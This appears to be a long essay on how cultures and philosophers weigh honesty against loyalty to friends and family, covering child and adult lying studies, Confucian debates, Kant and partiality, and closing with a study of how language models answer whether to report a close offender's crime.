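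Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that this was a bias against a whole way of thinking, which she associated with women. In her comparison of two children, a boy named Jake was certain that Heinz should steal because life outweighs everything else, while a girl named Amy considered what the wife's survival meant to her husband and said she might answer differently in another context. The scores from other countries also looked odd. Sachdeva and colleagues report that a review of research in 27 cultural groups found nobody at the highest level in any of the eight traditional tribal or village societies. In Ladakh, in northern India, Buddhist monks scored lower than laypeople, probably because the scoring rewarded a style of argument the monks didn't use, rather than because they had thought less about ethics.

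Sachdeva and colleagues think the deeper difference may be between moral systems built on rights, which people can demand, and systems built on duties, which people owe. The contrast fits the wedding story, where a system of rights gives a right only to the ticket's owner, but under a system of duties the man at the station has a duty to both the owner and the bridegroom and has to decide which is more pressing.

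### Children who judge lies for a group

The closest research on lying itself was done with children. In 1997, Lee, Cameron and colleagues compared how Chinese and Canadian children judged lies. Several of the same researchers later read new stories to children aged 7, 9 and 11 in both countries. In each story, a character could lie or tell the truth, and either choice would help a group and harm one person, or do the reverse. In two experiments, the children put themselves in the character's place and chose what to say. In another two, they decided whether the character's statement was a lie and how good or bad it was.

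Most children in both China and Canada correctly identified the lies and the truths, but the two groups disagreed about which to tell. Chinese children chose to lie when the lie helped the group but harmed one person, and they judged such lies less harshly than lies that helped one person but harmed the group. Canadian children did the opposite.

It is less clear that the Chinese children were being loyal, because a child who wanted to help as many classmates as possible would also have picked the group. Siding with a group is also different from siding with a friend. In the passenger dilemma, the friend is one person and the public is the larger party, so a child who always sides with the group might grow up to refuse to lie under oath for the friend. *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict* cites earlier work in which children aged 7 to 11 thought lies to protect a friend were easier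 to justify than lies to protect themselves or their group.

The pattern changes when the group has done something wrong. *Are children from collectivist cultures more likely to say it's okay to lie …?* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a study by Monica Sweet and colleagues of nearly 400 children aged 7 to 11, about half from a city in eastern China and half from the United States. The children heard about a team that cheated, either by bringing extra friends into a tug-of-war or by getting older children to help with a drawing, and about a team member who then lied or told the truth about it. The Chinese children were less tolerant of the lie than the Americans, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Few children in either country defended the liar by saying that she had stood by her group.

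This study resembles the passenger dilemma more than the stories about groups and individuals do, because the lie covers up a wrong. It is evidence against the simple idea that children from a culture that emphasises the group will lie for the group. However, the American children could differ from Canadian ones, and Sweet and colleagues accepted that children in rural China might have answered differently from these city children, who had more exposure to Western influences.

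All this research depends on stories, but researchers in China also secretly set up a real situation in which children aged 7, 9 and 11 had to decide whether to lie to conceal their own group's cheating. The older children lied more often. Children who approved of lying for the group in stories were also more likely to lie for their own group, which gives some reason to trust answers about imaginary cases. In another study, 96 Chinese children aged 4 and 5 played a game in which a lie would benefit both them and someone else. The study found a similar correlation between whether children predicted they would lie and whether they did.

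The tendency seems to continue into adolescence. *Moral Evaluations of Lying for One's Own Group* covers Chinese participants aged 9 to 17, who judged lies told to help a team representing the speaker's class, school or country. The 17-year-olds judged these lies less negatively than the younger participants did, whichever group the team represented. But without a comparison group from another country, we can't tell whether the difference reflects Chinese culture or just age, since American teenagers may also learn that people sometimes lie for their own group.

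In *When a Lie Is Not a Lie*, Wang, Bernas and Eberhard (2012) studied Chinese working-class mothers who taught their young children to be honest and also helped them learn when deception was appropriate. They argue that Chinese culture emphasises honesty in raising children but widely accepts deception that serves the collective good or maintains a relationship. A child raised this way learns both rules and gets a good deal of practice in telling which one applies. A researcher who asked the child only whether lying is bad would miss what the mother taught about when deception is appropriate.

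### What people would do and what they think right

Adults in the United States are more willing to shield a friend than their answers to the passenger dilemma suggest. In *Punish or Protect?*, Weidman, Sowden and colleagues (2019) found in ten studies with 2,847 participants that people consistently expected to protect someone close to them who had done wrong, especially when the wrong was a severe act of theft or sexual harassment. Participants' gender, politics and sensitivity to disgust made little difference.

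The effect was larger for severe crimes, which is surprising because a worse crime gives people more reason to call the police. But the effect is the difference between how people treat close and distant offenders. It could grow even if people became less willing to protect anyone as the crime got worse, as long as they gave up on strangers faster than on friends. A friend also has more to lose when the crime is serious.

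Soter, Berg and colleagues (2021) found in *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* that people expect to protect someone they love more than they think is morally right. In other experiments, participants were less willing to report a brother to the police than a stranger, even when the researchers made the facts unambiguous so that participants could not excuse him by assuming he was probably innocent.

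One explanation is that people know the right answer but expect to fall short of it out of weakness, as they might with a diet. On this view, what they say they should do reflects their idea of goodness, and what they say they would do is a failure to live up to it. Another explanation is that people take "morally right" to be a question about impartial rules, which they think are only part of what matters. A mother who says that she shouldn't hide her son from the police, but that she would, and would do it again, doesn't sound like someone describing a lapse. She may believe that a good mother hides her son, in which case what she says she would do also reflects part of her idea of goodness.

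Researchers could usefully follow up by asking people how they would feel afterwards. Someone who lied for the friend out of weakness would probably feel guilty about it. Someone who thought a good friend would lie might instead feel guilty about having told the truth.

The gap makes the high American score on the passenger dilemma less puzzling. The scoring counts some people who expect to lie as universalists, so the score could be high even if many Americans expect to do what Weidman's participants said they would.

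Whistleblowing poses a similar conflict in the workplace. Across five studies, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, found that people who valued fairness more, relative to loyalty, were more willing to report wrongdoing. Getting people to endorse one value or the other also changed how willing they were. This second result is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that thinking about fairness can make a person more willing to report. It also suggests that some people don't give loyalty a fixed weight, and that their answer depends partly on what they were just thinking about, which could include the previous item on a questionnaire.

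### Americans and Japanese on reporting a friend

Nearly all of this research on close offenders comes from the United States. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, count more than 25 experiments there, with nearly 9,000 participants. They considered two predictions plausible for Japan, where people traditionally think of themselves more as members of a group. The Japanese might protect close offenders more, because they feel more connected to them, or less, because they put society's interests above any individual's.

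In the first of four studies, 361 Americans and 336 Japanese each named someone they knew, either close or distant. They imagined seeing this person commit a minor or a serious crime, and then a police officer asking whether they had seen it. They rated how likely they were to report the crime from 1 to 6, and the researchers reversed the scale so that a higher number means more protection of the person.

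| | Distant offender | Close offender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.45 | 4.51 | 1.06 |
| Japan | 3.15 | 3.56 | 0.41 |

Americans and Japanese treated distant offenders much the same, but Americans protected close offenders much more than Japanese did. The Japanese average for a close offender was almost exactly at the middle of the scale, 3.5, so the typical Japanese participant was undecided, while the typical American leaned towards lying.

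The Americans and the Japanese also disagreed about what loyalty required. Baldwin and colleagues asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how loyal it was to tell the officer the truth and how loyal it was to deny having seen anything. Americans rated the denial about 2.4 points more loyal than the Japanese did, and the Japanese rated the truth about 2 points more loyal than the Americans did. The Japanese ratings of how loyal it was to report the crime hardly depended on whether the offender was close or distant, which Baldwin and colleagues interpret as loyalty to society. But the Japanese word for loyalty may have more public associations than the English one, and translating the materials into Japanese and back, as the researchers did, might not reveal that difference.

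If people can owe loyalty to society, the conflict between honesty and loyalty partly disappears. A Japanese participant who reports his friend can think of himself as both honest and loyal, while an American who does the same will probably feel that he chose honesty over loyalty.

Attitudes to the police may also explain the result. General trust in the police can't explain it by itself, because that should also have made the Japanese noticeably readier to report distant offenders. But Americans may expect their police and prisons to treat an offender more harshly, and may care about this only when the offender is a friend. They did report thinking more about the harm to the offender. The researchers' own explanation better fits the finding that the difference between the countries disappeared when participants imagined being the victims themselves, so that society had less at stake.

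The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. They recruited whoever signed up through online platforms and did not register their designs or analyses in advance. Participants also answered the questions about loyalty, harm and self-interest before saying what they would do. Those questions might have shifted them towards fairness or loyalty, as a short exercise did in the whistleblowing research, and might have affected Americans and Japanese differently.

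The result is roughly the opposite of what the passenger dilemma would suggest, since the Japanese gave fewer universalist answers there than the Americans did. The studies differ too much for either to refute the other. The passenger dilemma was put to managers in the 1990s and involved perjury to protect a reckless driver, while Baldwin and colleagues asked online workers about lying to a policeman to protect a thief. Still, anyone who learned from the surveys that Americans follow rules and the Japanese follow relationships would have predicted the wrong result.

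The Asian countries also differ from one another. Indians favoured the friend over the stranger much more than Americans did, the Japanese protected close offenders less than Americans did, and Chinese children judged a lie that covered up cheating more harshly than American children did. Psychologists have called all three cultures collectivist, but that label is a poor guide to whether someone will lie for a friend.

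### Disagreement within a country

Averages also hide how much people in one country disagree. The means and standard deviations published by Baldwin and colleagues suggest that if you picked one American and one Japanese participant at random from those who imagined a close offender, the American would be more protective only about two times in three. In the wedding story, you could guess an Indian adult's answer from nationality and be right 91% of the time, but if you guessed that an American would leave the ticket alone, you would be right only about 54% of the time.

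Elliot Turiel used variation of this kind to object to cultural psychology. His earlier research found that children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventions. They think a head teacher can permit chewing gum in class, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the head teacher says. In *The Culture of Morality* (2002), Turiel argues that people everywhere develop judgments about welfare, justice and rights, and use them to criticise the arrangements they live under. People who seem uncommitted to their community may be objecting that it is unfair.

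Wainryb and Recchia also argue, in *Moral lives across cultures*, that members of a culture are not interchangeable. People in the same culture disagree about what their experiences mean, and they sometimes resist its norms or succeed in changing them. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb grants that everyone develops in a culture and that this frames their moral life. The dispute is about what cultures are like, and whether a culture can have a single view of loyalty.

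People at the top of a society may disagree with those at the bottom. Sachdeva and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to cultural explanations, write that the higher castes in India define morality in a way that justifies their own position. A rule to stand by your family could suit the head of the household better than a daughter who wants to report him. An average of their answers would show moderate support for family loyalty, a view that perhaps neither of them holds.

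Moral judgments can differ more between classes than between countries. Sachdeva and colleagues report a study in which Jonathan Haidt and co-workers asked Brazilians and Americans about acts that were disrespectful but harmed nobody, such as cleaning a bathroom with the national flag. In both countries, poorer participants judged these acts to be as morally bad as harmful ones, while richer participants didn't consider them moral violations. If the study had sampled only rich Americans and poor Brazilians, the result would have looked like a difference between nations.

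People's judgments also vary from one situation to the next. In *Children's Reasoning about Interpersonal and Moral Conflicts*, Smetana, Killen and Turiel (1991) gave 48 children, in age groups averaging about 8, 11 and 14, stories in which justice conflicted with friendship, and systematically varied what was at stake on each side. The children generally put justice first, citing people's welfare or rights. This fits Turiel's view that children grasp justice early. Sachdeva and colleagues mention a study in Taiwan in which participants' scores on Kohlberg's scale could depend on whether they reasoned as a son or as a father.

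Cultural psychologists can accept nearly all of this. Some Indians would leave the ticket and many Americans would take it, but a difference of 45 percentage points on the wedding story is still too large to dismiss. Rebels aren't evidence that a culture has no norms, because those norms are what they rebel against.

Sachdeva and colleagues also question Turiel's categories. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar did not treat any of the transgressions as mere conventions. In another study, children in traditional Arab villages judged all the violations wrong, including some that the rules allowed. Sachdeva and colleagues add that Hindi has no exact equivalent of "morality", and that the closest word means something like the norms of society. If people disagree about what counts as moral, a researcher who decides in advance that justice is moral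 and friendship is personal has assumed part of what the study is meant to find out.

This reply is a stronger defense of Miller and Bersoff's result about duty and personal choice than of claims about whole nations. They found, rather than assumed, that Americans tended to see friendship as a personal matter when it conflicted with justice, and that Indians tended not to. Turiel and Wainryb are right that "Indians" here means about half of the 140 participants, and that farmers, priests and unhappy daughters-in-law might have answered differently.

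### What a fixed choice leaves out

Most of these studies make people choose between two acts, but in real life people look for a third. The man with the wedding rings could take the ticket and write down the owner's address so he can pay him back. A witness could urge the friend who was driving to admit his speed, and promise to help with the fine. A participant who dislikes both options still has to pick one, and researchers count his answer together with those of people who had no doubts.

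You might lie to the police to protect a friend and still punish him yourself, by making him return what he stole or by no longer speaking to him. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026), which reports five preregistered experiments with 2,170 people, treats punishment itself, and not only the decision to report, as dependent on the relationship. A scale that runs from reporting to protecting doesn't measure whether people who protect a friend also punish him privately.

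A single choice also shows what someone would do at only one level of stakes. Suppose one man would lie to spare his friend any sentence longer than a week, and another only to spare his friend a sentence longer than nine years. They will look the same if the story implies ten years in prison, because both will lie, but they will look like opposites if it implies one year, because only the first will. Researchers would have to vary only the length of the sentence to find where each man changes his mind.

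Kohlberg and Gilligan ran interviews because it helps to ask people for their reasons. But Haidt found that people often keep a moral judgment they can't defend when challenged. He concluded that people usually judge by intuition and think of reasons afterwards. If he is right, a participant who explains that he lied out of loyalty may only be giving a reason that people in his country find respectable.

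A one-word reason can mislead even when it is honest. An American and a Japanese participant could both say they value loyalty most, and the American could then lie to the police officer while the Japanese participant told him the truth.

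## Philosophical arguments on whether the disagreement is about goodness itself

Participants in experiments rarely get more than a few lines to explain themselves, but philosophers have written at length about honesty and loyalty for over two thousand years. We can learn from their work what someone who sides with his father, or with the court, might think he is defending, though not how many people share their views.

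### The son who reported his father

In the *Analects*, the ancient collection of Confucius's sayings, the governor of She boasts about an upright man in his village who testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that upright people in his own village are different. He says that fathers and sons there cover for each other, and that "uprightness lies in it".

The verb is hard to translate. In *《论语》(三)中·英对照版*, a Chinese–English edition, father and son "conceal" each other's misconduct. Huang (2017) prefers "not disclose" in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*. A son who keeps quiet about the sheep fails to disclose the theft, but if he tells the magistrate that the family bought it at market, he is lying, as the passenger is if he swears that the car was going 20 miles per hour.

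It is also puzzling that Confucius calls this upright (*zhi*) rather than loving or loyal. Many of his defenders think he and the governor use the word in two senses. On their reading, the governor means impartiality, which requires a man to treat his father like any other thief. Confucius means being true to one's feelings, and a son who loves his father can't sincerely denounce him. Critics think Confucius simply put family above honesty.

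Huang disagrees with both. He cites early texts in which being *zhi* includes straightening what is crooked, so an upright son also tries to make his father upright. The son remonstrates, which means telling his father gently, and as often as necessary, that he did wrong and should return the sheep. A father whose son has reported him will resent it and stop listening. The authorities can punish him, but Confucius thought punishment deters people without making them ashamed. On this interpretation, the governor and Confucius have much the same ideal of uprightness and disagree about which act best expresses it.

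In a later version of the story, the son reports his father, offers to take the punishment himself, and then escapes it by pointing out how trustworthy and filial he has been. Confucius complains that the son used one father to earn two reputations. But Huang thinks Confucius would also have disapproved of a sincere informer, because the informer would still lose his chance to reform his father.

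Huang insists that the son may not obstruct an investigation. If the driver in the passenger dilemma were his father, Huang's upright son would apparently refuse to swear that the car was going 20, but he wouldn't volunteer that it was going 35. The questionnaire would classify him as a universalist, unless he thought his father had a definite right to expect the lie. So a person can follow Confucius and still give the typical Swiss answer.

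A story from Mencius, a later Confucian, makes this interpretation harder to accept. He imagines that the father of the sage emperor Shun has killed someone. Shun must not stop his minister of justice from making the arrest, but he may give up the throne, secretly carry his father off to the seashore and live with him there. Huang regards the exile as a punishment Shun imposes on himself and a chance to reform his father, but Shun still seems to be helping a killer escape.

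### Liu Qingping and Guo Qiyong

Since the early 2000s, Chinese philosophers have argued about whether these stories encourage corruption. Liu Qingping, the leading critic, accepts in *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?* (2009) that we may favour our relatives. If his mother and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he thinks he may save his mother, but may not use the stranger as a springboard to reach her.

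In Liu's view, the son who hides the theft does something like that. The sheep may have been all that a poor family owned, and the son's silence helps his father keep a good name he doesn't deserve while the victims go without their property. Liu's highest principle is "harm no one and benefit human beings", and he thinks family love is good only within the limits of that principle. He believes Confucius and Mencius accepted the principle too, except when it conflicted with family love.

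Liu also doubts that people who conceal things only stay silent. He thinks the teaching has encouraged Chinese officials to lie to protect the government's reputation. The powerful benefit most from a rule that excuses covering up for relatives, since they are the ones who can do it successfully.

Guo Qiyong, the best-known defender, thinks Liu is wrong about how family love relates to general benevolence. In *More Than For The Sake of Defense*, Guo (2009) treats love of family as the root from which concern for other people grows. Someone who learned to set that love aside whenever a rule required it would damage the source of his concern for strangers. Liu replies that concern for others won't grow well from family love that involves hiding wrongdoing. A boy who sees his parents hide a theft learns loyalty, but he also learns that the victim doesn't matter much.

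Guo also sees mutual concealment as a restraint on power. The Legalists, who wanted a strong state, supported punishing whole families for one member's crime and getting relatives to inform on each other. Confucians used the idea of mutual concealment to oppose them. Guo points out that modern law does not oblige relatives to testify against one another. He overstates this, since countries differ in which relatives they excuse. These exemptions also let relatives stay silent but not lie under oath, and they don't usually extend to friends.

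Part of this dispute is about facts. Liu expects concealment to protect corrupt officials, while Guo expects it to protect families from the state, and historians could find plenty of examples of both. But even in a village with no officials, Liu would object to hiding the theft, because someone has lost a sheep. And Guo's argument about the root of benevolence would still apply under a government he trusted completely.

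### Kant on a duty to everyone

Timmermann calls truthfulness Kant's "go-to duty" because Kant used it as an example in many of his works. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant objected that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He argued that if a murderer asks whether your friend is hiding in your house, you don't owe the murderer the truth, because nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

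Kant, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, replied that if you can't avoid answering yes or no, you may not lie even to the murderer. Lying would wrong humanity in general, because you would be helping to make people's declarations worthless, along with all the rights that depend on contracts. It would not wrong the murderer, who is unjustly forcing you to speak. Kant thought that a person who asks for exceptions has already rejected the principle that makes declarations worth anything, whether or not one lie would bring down the courts.

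Kant wrote that the duty to tell the truth "makes no distinction between persons", so it can't matter that the man in the house is your friend. He also answered the question that Stouffer and Toby would ask their students about 150 years later, arguing that if the friend had a right to demand a lie, he would have a claim "opposed to all law".

Few people now accept Kant's conclusion about the murderer, and even his admirers disagree about it. Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, thinks the position cannot be salvaged, but that Kant's essay helps explain why he considered truthfulness necessary for a state governed by law. *Bidding farewell to Kant's murderer at the door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that one not only may but must deny that the fugitive is there.

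Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, argues that critics have misread Kant's essay on lying as being about personal virtue when it is about law. On her interpretation, people have no general legal right to hear the truth from you, because they are free not to believe what you say. You wrong a particular person in law only if your lie damages his reputation or tricks him into a contract. The more general wrong that Kant describes is punishable only when you lie to a public authority or on its behalf. Varden adds that the Nazis were not a public authority in Kant's sense, so people hiding Jews had no duty to be truthful to them.

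Kant's ban on lying is much easier to defend in the passenger dilemma than in the case of the murderer. The passenger testifies in court under oath about a friend who did break the law and faces a legal penalty rather than death. Varden's interpretation also makes the duty depend on circumstances, since the same principle forbids perjury in a proper court and permits lying to a Nazi officer. But her case is extreme, and a Kantian might still regard a slow or occasionally corrupt court as a public authority.

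### Permitted and required partiality

Kant's duty is the same towards everyone, but many philosophers think that friendship gives us further reasons. In *The ethics of partiality*, Lange (2022) asks whether we may sometimes favour people close to us when something else would be better from an impartial point of view, and whether we sometimes must. The possible answers give four positions.

| Position | Are we sometimes free to favour a friend? | Must we sometimes favour a friend? |
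|---|---|---|
| No partiality | No | No |
| Permitted partiality only | Yes | No |
| Required partiality only | No | Yes |
| Full partiality | Yes | Yes |

Lange thinks that most people intuitively accept full partiality, the view that we are sometimes permitted and sometimes required to favour our friends. Indian and American participants in Miller and Bersoff's study differed over whether favouring a friend was permitted or required when the friend's needs conflicted with justice.

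A person can believe in strong duties to friends and still refuse to commit perjury, because such duties can be strong in several ways. Lange observes that we may have to sacrifice more for a brother than for a stranger, and that if both need help, we may have to help the brother first. Neither point settles the passenger dilemma, where helping the friend means wronging someone else. To justify helping the friend there, the duty to the friend must also make it easier to justify harming a third person. Lange describes this as a further claim that some philosophers make about duties to people close to us.

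One objection to such duties is that we don't choose many of them. Nobody chooses his parents, so it can seem unfair that he owes them so much. The objection is weaker for friends, whom we do choose, though agreeing to be someone's friend doesn't mean agreeing to lie in court for him. Another objection is that these duties are unfair to outsiders. If A and B become friends and take on special duties to each other, C is worse off, because he loses whenever A has to choose between him and B. Defenders can reply that A now owes B more without owing C any less. That reply works well enough when A spends his evenings with B, but in the passenger dilemma C is the pedestrian, and the lie deprives him of evidence he would otherwise have had.

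Philosophers also disagree about where duties to friends come from. Those whom Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, calls impartialists derive these duties from general ones, such as keeping promises and taking care not to hurt people who are vulnerable to us. Partialists think at least some of them come from the relationship itself. Brogaard imagines a man who has promised to lend one of his two cars to his wife and the other to his builder, but one is stolen. He can excuse himself to the builder by mentioning his promise to his wife, but not the reverse. If the promises and the needs are otherwise alike, only the marriage explains the difference.

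She also discusses the film *Death in Brunswick*, which she takes from Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett. Carl accidentally kills a man and begs his best friend, Dave, not to call the police. Dave hides the body in someone else's coffin, and he and Carl later tell the dead man's wife and son that they don't know what happened to him. Brogaard thinks that Dave committed serious wrongs but did not fail as a friend. On this view, two people who seem to disagree about Dave may be answering different questions, one about whether he was a good friend and the other about whether he acted wrongly.

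### One idea of goodness in different circumstances

Suppose Anna thinks the passenger should refuse to swear that the driver was going 20 miles per hour, and Luis thinks he should swear to it. They might share a concept of goodness and apply it to different circumstances.

1. Anna and Luis both think that people should be honest with a fair court and should protect a friend from an unfair one.
2. Anna pictures a fair court and Luis an unfair one.
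3. This difference explains why they answer differently.
4. So they don't disagree about what is good.

To test this, researchers could give Anna and Luis the same friend, the same oath and a court they both trust, and tell them that the pedestrian broke a leg and that the friend faces six months in a decent prison. If the argument is right, Luis should now agree with Anna. More generally, answers from different countries should converge as researchers describe the court as fairer. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner didn't tell their respondents how fair the court was, so their scores can't test this directly.

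If Luis still thinks the passenger should lie under oath, another circumstance might explain it. Perhaps his friends all count on one another to lie in court, so refusing would be like breaking a promise, while Anna's friends have no such understanding. A careful researcher would remove this difference too, for example by having the driver tell both of them that he doesn't expect the lie.

At some point, citing further circumstances no longer explains the disagreement. The philosopher Lao Siguang, whose view Huang discusses, compares an upright person to a fair employer, who asks strong workers to move more stones than weak ones. Similarly, an upright person treats a father who steals differently from a stranger who steals. But Huang points out that Lao hasn't explained why we should shield the father and report the stranger, rather than the reverse. Almost any two moral codes share a principle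 as vague as "treat people appropriately". For the argument to be worth testing, its defenders have to state the common principle precisely enough to predict Luis's answer.

### Disagreements that would survive full information

Anna and Luis might differ in other beliefs besides their trust in a court. In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias ask which moral disagreements would remain if people knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. Many moral realists, who think that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone believes, expect most disagreements to disappear under those conditions. They usually attribute existing disagreements to ignorance, bias or bad reasoning.

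Doris and Plakias doubt that this will always work. They cite, for example, research on honour in the American South by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who sent employers across the United States letters from an invented job applicant admitting to a crime. In some letters he had killed a man who taunted him about having slept with his fiancée, and in others he had stolen cars. Southern employers responded more sympathetically than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. Doris and Plakias find no difference in factual beliefs or in rationality that would plausibly explain this.

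A realist could answer that Southerners may believe an unavenged insult invites further attacks, a factual belief that could be false. Nobody has ever had full information, so we can only guess what people would think if they had it. Still, Doris and Plakias have a good method. They check the evidence for each proposed explanation instead of assuming that some misunderstanding must be responsible.

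The method is harder to apply to friendship because realists often explain disagreement by partiality, which they hope to remove. That is sensible in many disputes, since a landlord's income may strongly influence his opinion about rent control. But Luis thinks that a witness should be partial to his friend, so if we count Luis's opinion only when he judges impartially, we have decided against him in advance. A fairer condition would exclude the influence of his own interests, such as wanting lifts home from the driver, but allow that of his friendship.

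### The same values in a different order

Suppose Luis trusts the court, knows the facts, and has nothing to gain, but still thinks the passenger should lie. He and Anna may then hold the same values but rank them differently.

1. Both of them count the lie as a reason to refuse and the friend's trouble as a reason to swear.
2. They agree about the facts.
3. They still reach opposite conclusions.
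4. So they give the same reasons different priority.

In an old Chinese story, Shi She, a chief minister in the state of Chu, chased a murderer and discovered that the man was his father. As Huang tells it, Shi let him go, had himself put in jail, and sent word to the king that he deserved to die. He explained that punishing his father would have made him a bad son, but letting a murderer go made him a disloyal minister. The king was unwilling to punish him, but Shi killed himself anyway. He put his father before the law but still thought the law had a claim on him. Distrust of the authorities can't explain his choice, because he was one of them and believed he deserved the penalty.

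A difference in how people rank honesty and loyalty, even if they all care about both, could also explain the odd result in the workshops, where a worse injury made universalists less willing to lie and particularists more willing. Let *s* be the seriousness of the injury, and suppose for simplicity that it increases the friend's need for help and the wrongness of shielding him equally. If a person gives honesty a weight of *w* here and loyalty a weight of 1 − *w*, the case for lying is (1 − *w*)*s* − *ws*, which equals (1 − 2*w*)*s*. With *w* at 0.7 this is −0.4*s*, so a worse injury makes Anna more opposed to lying. With *w* at 0.3 it is +0.4*s*, so a worse injury makes Luis more in favour of it.

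In the trusted-court case, Anna and Luis should therefore keep disagreeing, but each should recognise the other's reason and feel that something is lost whichever act is right. They should also respond in the same way to a change that affects only one side. If the sentence rises from six months to thirty years and the injury is still a broken leg, both should become more sympathetic to the lie, even if Luis accepts it at six months and Anna only at twenty years. Kant would never accept it. Liu is willing to favour his mother when it harms nobody, but he wouldn't accept a lie that violated someone's basic rights. People like Kant and Liu also rank honesty or harmlessness above loyalty, but no increase in the sentence would change their answer.

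Anna and Luis would both list honesty and loyalty as good, but they disagree about what is right when the two conflict because they weight them differently. Two judges at a diving competition can disagree in the same way. Both value difficulty and execution, each knows what the other is looking for, and they agree about most dives, but they choose different winners because they give the two criteria different weights. If a person's concept of goodness includes how he settles such conflicts, as it must to guide his choices, then Anna's and Luis's concepts partly differ.

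### Whether "good" means the same thing

Anna and Luis might also be using "good" and "right" for different things, in which case they don't contradict each other. *The Case of the Upright Man in the Analects* (Sun, 2023) discusses a similar possibility for "uprightness", which has both a psychological and a moral interpretation. If the governor meant impartiality and Confucius meant sincere feeling, both could have been correct about their own villages.

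A general version of the argument relies on a theory of how words refer. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. When people there say "water", they refer to XYZ, because they learned to use the word for XYZ. Richard Boyd, a moral realist, proposed that moral words work similarly, so that "good" refers to whatever property has regulated people's use of the word over time. His proposal gives the following argument about Anna and Luis.

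1. A moral word refers to the property that regulates its use in a community.
2. In Anna's community, obedience to impartial rules regulates the use of "right". In Luis's, faithfulness to particular people does.
3. So "right" refers to different properties when Anna and Luis use it.
4. So "it is right to refuse" can be true when Anna says it, and "it is right to swear" can be true when Luis says it.

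Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons think an argument like this shows what is wrong with Boyd's theory. In *Troubles on Moral Twin Earth* (1992) and related papers, they imagine a planet whose people use moral words much as we do, to evaluate actions and decide what to do. They suppose that the good consequences of acts regulate our moral words, while something closer to a system of duties regulates theirs, perhaps because they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less. If Boyd were right, an Earthling who called an act right and a Twin Earthling who called it wrong would be talking past each other, as they would be about "water". But to most people, the two seem to really disagree about what is right. Horgan and Timmons conclude that a moral word doesn't get its meaning just from the property that regulates its use.

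Realists have several replies. David Merli suggests that what moral words refer to depends on how people would use them after a great deal of reflection and argument, and usage on the two planets might converge by then. Others hold that some properties are much more natural candidates for a word to refer to, so people on both planets could be referring to the same property even if those on at least one planet often apply the word wrongly. If either reply is right, Anna and Luis can be talking about the same thing, and one of them can be mistaken. Janice Dowell, more sceptically, argues that speaking English well gives us no special knowledge of what words mean in an imaginary language, so our impression that people on the two planets disagree is poor evidence.

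Dowell's point has less force against the comparison between Anna and Luis, because real people translate one another's moral words and use the translations to argue. When the governor gave his example of an upright man, Confucius replied that upright people in his village behave differently. He seems to have been challenging the example rather than pointing out that they were using *zhi* in two senses. This is weak evidence, since people can argue for hours before they notice an ambiguity.

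Explaining the supposed ambiguity to Anna and Luis would give better evidence. When an Englishman and an American find that they mean different games by "football", they stop arguing about whether players may throw the ball. If "right" is ambiguous in the same way, Anna, who calls refusing to swear right, and Luis, who calls swearing right, should each accept that the other has not made a mistake. The prediction is the same when the court is trusted, because the ambiguity has nothing to do with courts.

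If both of them had been in the car and the court called them both as witnesses, they could agree to say "right-A" and "right-L", but they would still have to decide what to tell the judge. If each did what he or she thought best, one would swear to 35 and the other to 20. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have argued that people can disagree in this way even when they mean different things by a word, because they are also arguing about which meaning should guide what they do. Anna would probably tell Luis that he shouldn't lie, and he probably wouldn't be satisfied to hear that this is only how she uses the word "right".

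## Tests of which side language models take

If Anna and Luis asked a language model what to tell the judge, it would have to side with one of them or avoid choosing. We can't predict its answer just from knowing that it was trained on text by people on both sides, so researchers have given models similar conflicts and counted the answers.

### Three questions about the same crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 1,296 short prompts in English. In each prompt, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes were assault, burglary and fraud, each at four levels of severity. Assault ranged from a shove in a hallway to an attack that put the victim in hospital with fractures, and fraud ranged from adding $20 to a travel expense to adding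 $20,000 to a department's travel budget.

Each prompt ended by asking whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?" The first question calls for a should-judgment, and the other two call for would-predictions, answers about what people or the model itself would do. Three questions, four levels of severity and four of closeness make 48 combinations, and the researchers wrote 27 versions of each by varying the crime and the wording. The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

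On average, the models said yes to reporting more than 90% of the time, both when asked what is right and when asked what they would do themselves. When asked what people do, they said yes only about half the time. That figure is the share of yes answers, not the share of witnesses the models expect to report. A model that expected 60% of witnesses to report every one of these crimes could say yes each time and score 100%. The models said yes more often when the crime was worse and less often when the offender was closer to the witness, but closeness affected their predictions about people much more than their other answers.

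One prompt concerned a best friend who breaks into a home and steals the valuables. Asked whether it is right to report him, OpenAI's o3-mini answered yes, because personal relationships "shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act". Asked whether people report him, it answered no, because loyalty and the distress of betraying a friend may override the impulse to report. So the model can describe how loyalty influences people, but loyalty barely affects its own verdict on what is right.

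Soter and colleagues found that people tend to think it right to report a friend more often than they expect to do it themselves. Language models' answers about what they would do stay close to their answers about what is right.

The researchers call the difference between the models' predictions and their decisions an inconsistency, which seems too strong, because a doctor can predict that most of her patients will keep smoking and still advise all of them to stop. The difference matters more if loyalty to the friend is a moral reason and not just a temptation. In o3-mini's answer, loyalty is only something that keeps people from doing what is right.

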